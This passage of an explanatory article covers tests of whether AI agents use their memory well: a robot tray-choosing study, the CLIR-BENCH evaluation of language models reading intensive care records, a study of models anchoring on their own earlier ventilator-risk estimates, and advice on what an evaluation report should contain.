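In the swapping task, the memory slightly changed every movement but never changed which tray the robot chose. Yet the robot succeeded less often when Zhang and colleagues cleared its memory during ordinary runs. A deletion test alone would have suggested that the robot was using its memory well, and would not have shown that the memory made no useful difference to the choice of tray.

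They also compared histories in which the robot took different detours from the same tray. It chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one detour and 75.7% after the other, so this irrelevant difference had almost no effect. The errors in returning the block were concentrated on one tray. The robot was right only 11.5% of the time when that tray was the target, and between 86.5% and 97.9% of the time for the other three.

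### Language models reading intensive care records

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIR-BENCH*, tested how well language models read patients' trajectories. Their benchmark has 6,600 multiple-choice questions about 500 intensive care stays, divided into 11 tasks. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. One task asks how a measurement changed over time. For example, a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, might have been stable, or might have gone up, then down, then up again. These are the scores of the nine general-purpose models with the full record:

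| Model | Recognising trends | Average over all 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 26.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25.0% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 21.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.3% | 25.0% |

Eight models built for time series scored between 16.5% and 28.7% on trends. Only GPT-5.4 mini scored clearly above the 25% expected from guessing, and that result is uncertain. All its scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that it answered 60 questions per task instead of 600. On 60 questions, guessing would reach 35% about one time in twenty. Qwen3.6-27B scored far below chance, so a bias toward wrong options or a problem in reading its answers may have affected its results.

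Access to the full record did not always help. Qwen3.6-27B and ITFormer, one of the time-series models, were less accurate with it than with only the question and the options. The Qwen3.5 models improved, and two forecasting models hardly changed. Most models also gained little when Nie and colleagues gave them only the readings that determined the answer, so finding those readings in a long record was not the only difficulty.

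Nie and colleagues then ran a version of the matched pair test. In some cases they edited the decisive readings so that the correct answer changed, and in others they edited readings that should not affect it. In every group of models, fewer than 1.2% of answers on average changed correctly after a decisive edit. Stability scores for the irrelevant edits were at or below the 25% expected from random choice.

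These two results are hard to reconcile. If a correct change means choosing the right option both before and after the edit, a model that guessed each time would do this in about 6% of cases. The low rate therefore shows that the models failed the test, but it doesn't show why.

The edit test covered only the Qwen models, ITFormer and the two forecasting models. It did not include GPT-5.4 mini or Kimi 2.6, which had the best overall scores. Nie and colleagues also tested none of the leading models of late 2026. Their results are a warning about small and inexpensive models, but do not show whether the leading ones have the same problem.

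### Evidence and earlier conclusions

An agent's history may contain its own earlier judgments as well as evidence. For example, a record that the pressure was 85 an hour ago is evidence, while a note that the agent put the patient's risk at 70% is a conclusion that may have been wrong.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a language model estimated the chance that the patient would need one within the next day. The model saw only the patient's data in one condition and also saw its own previous assessment in the other.

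Across 4,580 later estimates by Qwen3-8B, seeing the earlier assessment increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. Some of this increase may come from a general upward shift, since the estimates rose by 9.5 points on average. At most half of the patients at these time points went on to need a ventilator within a day, so raising every estimate would increase the error more often than reduce it.

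Zeng and Zhang isolated the effect of the earlier conclusion by keeping the current data the same and changing only the risk stated in the previous assessment. Raising that risk from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. They had made up the earlier figure, so it contained no information about the patient. The model had no way to detect this, and a doctor might also give some weight to a colleague's estimate, but the result shows how one bad estimate can distort the next. The average error was 59 points when the invented figure pointed away from what later happened, compared with 33 when it pointed towards the actual outcome.

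The same model responded much better to changes in the evidence. Zeng and Zhang held the earlier assessment fixed and added new readings that showed the patient's breathing getting worse or better. The estimate rose in at least 97% of the cases with worse readings and fell in at least 87% of those with better ones. Repeating the old readings left it unchanged in 97% of cases. However, a strong deterioration raised the estimate by 45 points, while an equally large improvement lowered it by only 26. Part of this gap exists because a low estimate has little room to fall, but some of it remained after Zeng and Zhang allowed for this. A model with this bias could treat a recovering patient as high-risk for too long.

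An earlier conclusion can also make an agent count the same evidence twice. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{strength of the new evidence}.$$

Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of needing a ventilator, or odds of 1 to 4. A reading that is four times as common in patients who will need one as in those who won't raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the agent later starts from 50% and counts the same reading again, it reaches odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, without any new evidence. A belief state avoids this by combining the old belief only with new observations. Zeng and Zhang's model received its earlier assessment along with a summary of the past 24 hours, which included measurements it had already used. Double counting may therefore have contributed to the errors, although the experiment did not test for it.

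Telling the model to assess the current evidence first, or warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong, slightly weakened the influence of the earlier figure but did not reduce the error, and the warning increased it a little. Zeng and Zhang also tried keeping the effect of the earlier assessment only when several measurements had moved in the same direction. This brought the average error close to that of the model without an earlier assessment, but mainly because it ignored the earlier assessment in 94% of cases.

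The eight models in the study were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In all eight, the earlier assessment increased the error more often than it reduced it. This problem was smaller in the larger Qwen and Mistral models than in the smaller ones, but slightly greater in the larger MedGemma model. Larger models from the leading companies might do better, but the study did not test them. The controlled experiments used only Qwen3-8B, whose predictions were barely better than guessing to begin with (an AUC of about 0.54).

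A matched pair test can also vary the agent's earlier conclusions. The two cases would contain the same past and present evidence but different earlier risk estimates from the agent. If those estimates add no information beyond the evidence, the right decision is the same in both cases.

### What a test report should contain

A useful report lets readers see both what the agent had in its state and what it did with it. It should give:

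- the contents of the state, including how far back it goes, how the software shortens it, and whether it includes the agent's own earlier conclusions
- the results of any test for missing history, with the amount of data and the threshold
- separate scores for pairs in which the history should change the decision and pairs in which it should not, counting a pair only if both decisions are right
- the number of pairs, how often the agent repeated each one, and whether it was right every time
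- results for each type of case, since an average can hide a failure as specific as the robot's trouble with one tray
- the exact model and software settings, and results from longer runs in which the agent's decisions affect what happens next

Researchers should also set the rules for including a pair before they see the agent's answers. Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs whose present situations did not match exactly, but they never excluded a pair because of what the robot did.

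A test should count rare cases separately, because a random sample contains few of them. If the pressure trend changes the right decision for 1% of patients, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten such patients. Even if the agent handled all ten correctly, its true failure rate on such patients could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it made no mistakes on 300 pairs written to test these cases, the upper limit would be about 1%, at least for cases like those in the test.

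The report should then include how often these cases occur in ordinary use, which cannot be measured with specially written pairs. Zhang and colleagues searched 96 ordinary robot runs for the kind of decision they had tested and found it in 86. Such decisions might be far less common in a hospital. If an agent withheld the drug from 20% of falling patients, and falling patients made up 1% of the ward, the earlier example implies about six extra bad outcomes per 10,000 patients.
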